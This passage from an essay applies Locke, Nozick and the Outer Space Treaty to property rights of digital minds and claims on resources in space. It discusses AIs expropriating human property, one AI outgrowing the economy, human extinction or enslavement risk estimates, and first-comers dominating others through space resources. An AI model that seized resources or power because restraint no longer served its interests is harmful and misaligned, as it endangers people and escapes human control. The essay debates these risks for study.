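Property rights may also be hard to restore once somebody breaks them. Filan imagines that each AI has a 0.5% chance of attempting expropriation, and that one attempt makes others more likely. With 200 AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one tries would be about 63%. Assadi finds this worrying and suggests that AIs might police one another. Assadi puts the risk of a disaster such as human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5 to 10% even if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. The main danger is that one AI, or one closely coordinated group, might outgrow the rest of the economy so quickly that it needed nobody else's confidence, and the fear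 of being next would no longer restrain anyone.

These arguments concern what would be prudent for AIs, and none of them shows that human holdings are just. Thomas Jefferson planned to press American Indians into giving up most of their land in return for farming tools and training. Assadi calls the plan economically rational but adds, "I'm not saying it was just." Owners who fear a precedent have a reason to leave existing possessions alone, including stolen ones. An investor might be as nervous about returning the Black Hills to the Sioux as about an ordinary confiscation, even though on Nozick's theory the return could be rectification and the confiscation theft.

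Assadi's own proposal needs a theory of justice to make this distinction. It would take AIs away from the companies that now own them, and a cautious investor could also find that precedent frightening. Assadi compares it to the end of slavery, when slaveholders lost their slaves but kept their other property. The comparison works if nobody could justly own a person in the first place, which is a claim about rights. Conversely, if a single powerful AI could safely rob everyone, it would lose its prudential reason to hold back, but the robbery would be just as unjust.

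### Asteroids and sunlight

So far our digital mind has bought what it owns from others. It might gain much more by claiming unowned resources, nearly all of which lie beyond the earth. The earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the sun's light. A mind in a machine needs no air, food or return journey, and it could travel as a radio signal once a receiver was in place. Digital minds could therefore reach most of these resources before humans.

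The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars "national appropriation" of outer space by claims of sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means, but it does not explicitly address ownership of extracted materials. The United States passed a law in 2015 that lets its citizens and companies own the resources they extract from asteroids and other bodies, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have since passed laws of their own. Supporters compare space mining to fishing on the high seas, where nobody owns the water but a crew owns its catch. In Locke's terms, a miner may own the acorns but not the field. This distinction breaks down when a company mines the whole of a small asteroid, because extracting all the material also takes the asteroid itself.

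Under the treaty, each state is also responsible for what its private companies do in space and must authorise and supervise them. A digital mind with no legal standing could not get authorisation in its own name, so it would have to work for a company, which would own the ore.

A historical theorist may think the mind is entitled to more than these laws allow. Filmer's objection to the founders of property applies to the treaty too, since the states that signed it could not consent on behalf of digital minds that did not yet exist. If space was unowned in 1967, it is hard to see how a group of governments could reserve it. If it belonged to all mankind, then the first-comers' defence of land on earth is weaker too, because the earth presumably also belonged to all mankind before anyone fenced it.

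It is unclear how much the first arrival could claim. Nozick asked whether an astronaut who clears a place on Mars has mixed his labour with that plot, the whole planet or the entire uninhabited universe. Locke would limit the claim to what the claimant can use. That rules out claiming a planet by landing a probe on it, but it would do little to limit machines that can increase their use by building more machines. Nor could anyone object that these machines were wasting sunlight, since nearly all of it now goes unused.

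Nozick's proviso would probably permit very large claims, because a digital mind that collects sunlight beyond the orbit of Mars takes nothing that any human now uses. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that whoever first seizes these resources could dominate everyone else without fighting and without making anyone worse off in absolute terms. It compares this to Russia, which used a temporary military advantage to expand its territory fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900 and still benefits from the land. But Russia took much of that land from people who lived there. An entitlement theorist would object less to claims on the asteroid belt, where no one lives.

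Human latecomers could ask for an equal share of space, as left-libertarians would allow, but they would then have to share the earth on the same terms. Whether they would gain depends on how much space is worth. In the table, humans own all of the earth's natural resources, which are worth 100 units. With the original 792 billion digital minds, equal shares would give humans 1% of the combined resources of the earth and space.

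| Value of resources in space | Human total if first-comers keep what they claim | Human total under equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 11 |
| 9,900 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 10,001 |

If space is worth more than 99 times as much as the earth, humans as a group would do better under the equal shares they were trying to avoid. Most poor humans would do better well before that point, since they own so little of the earth now. But more resources would also support more minds. If the digital population grew a hundredfold, the 10,001 units in the last row would fall to about 100.

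Nozick's own theory might also give humans some claim, if claims in space weaken over time as the claim to the medicinal substance in his example might. Suppose digital minds claim an asteroid in 2060 that humans would otherwise have reached in 2110. The claim leaves humans no worse off until 2110, but after that the minds might have to open the asteroid to them or compensate them for the loss of something they would have had.
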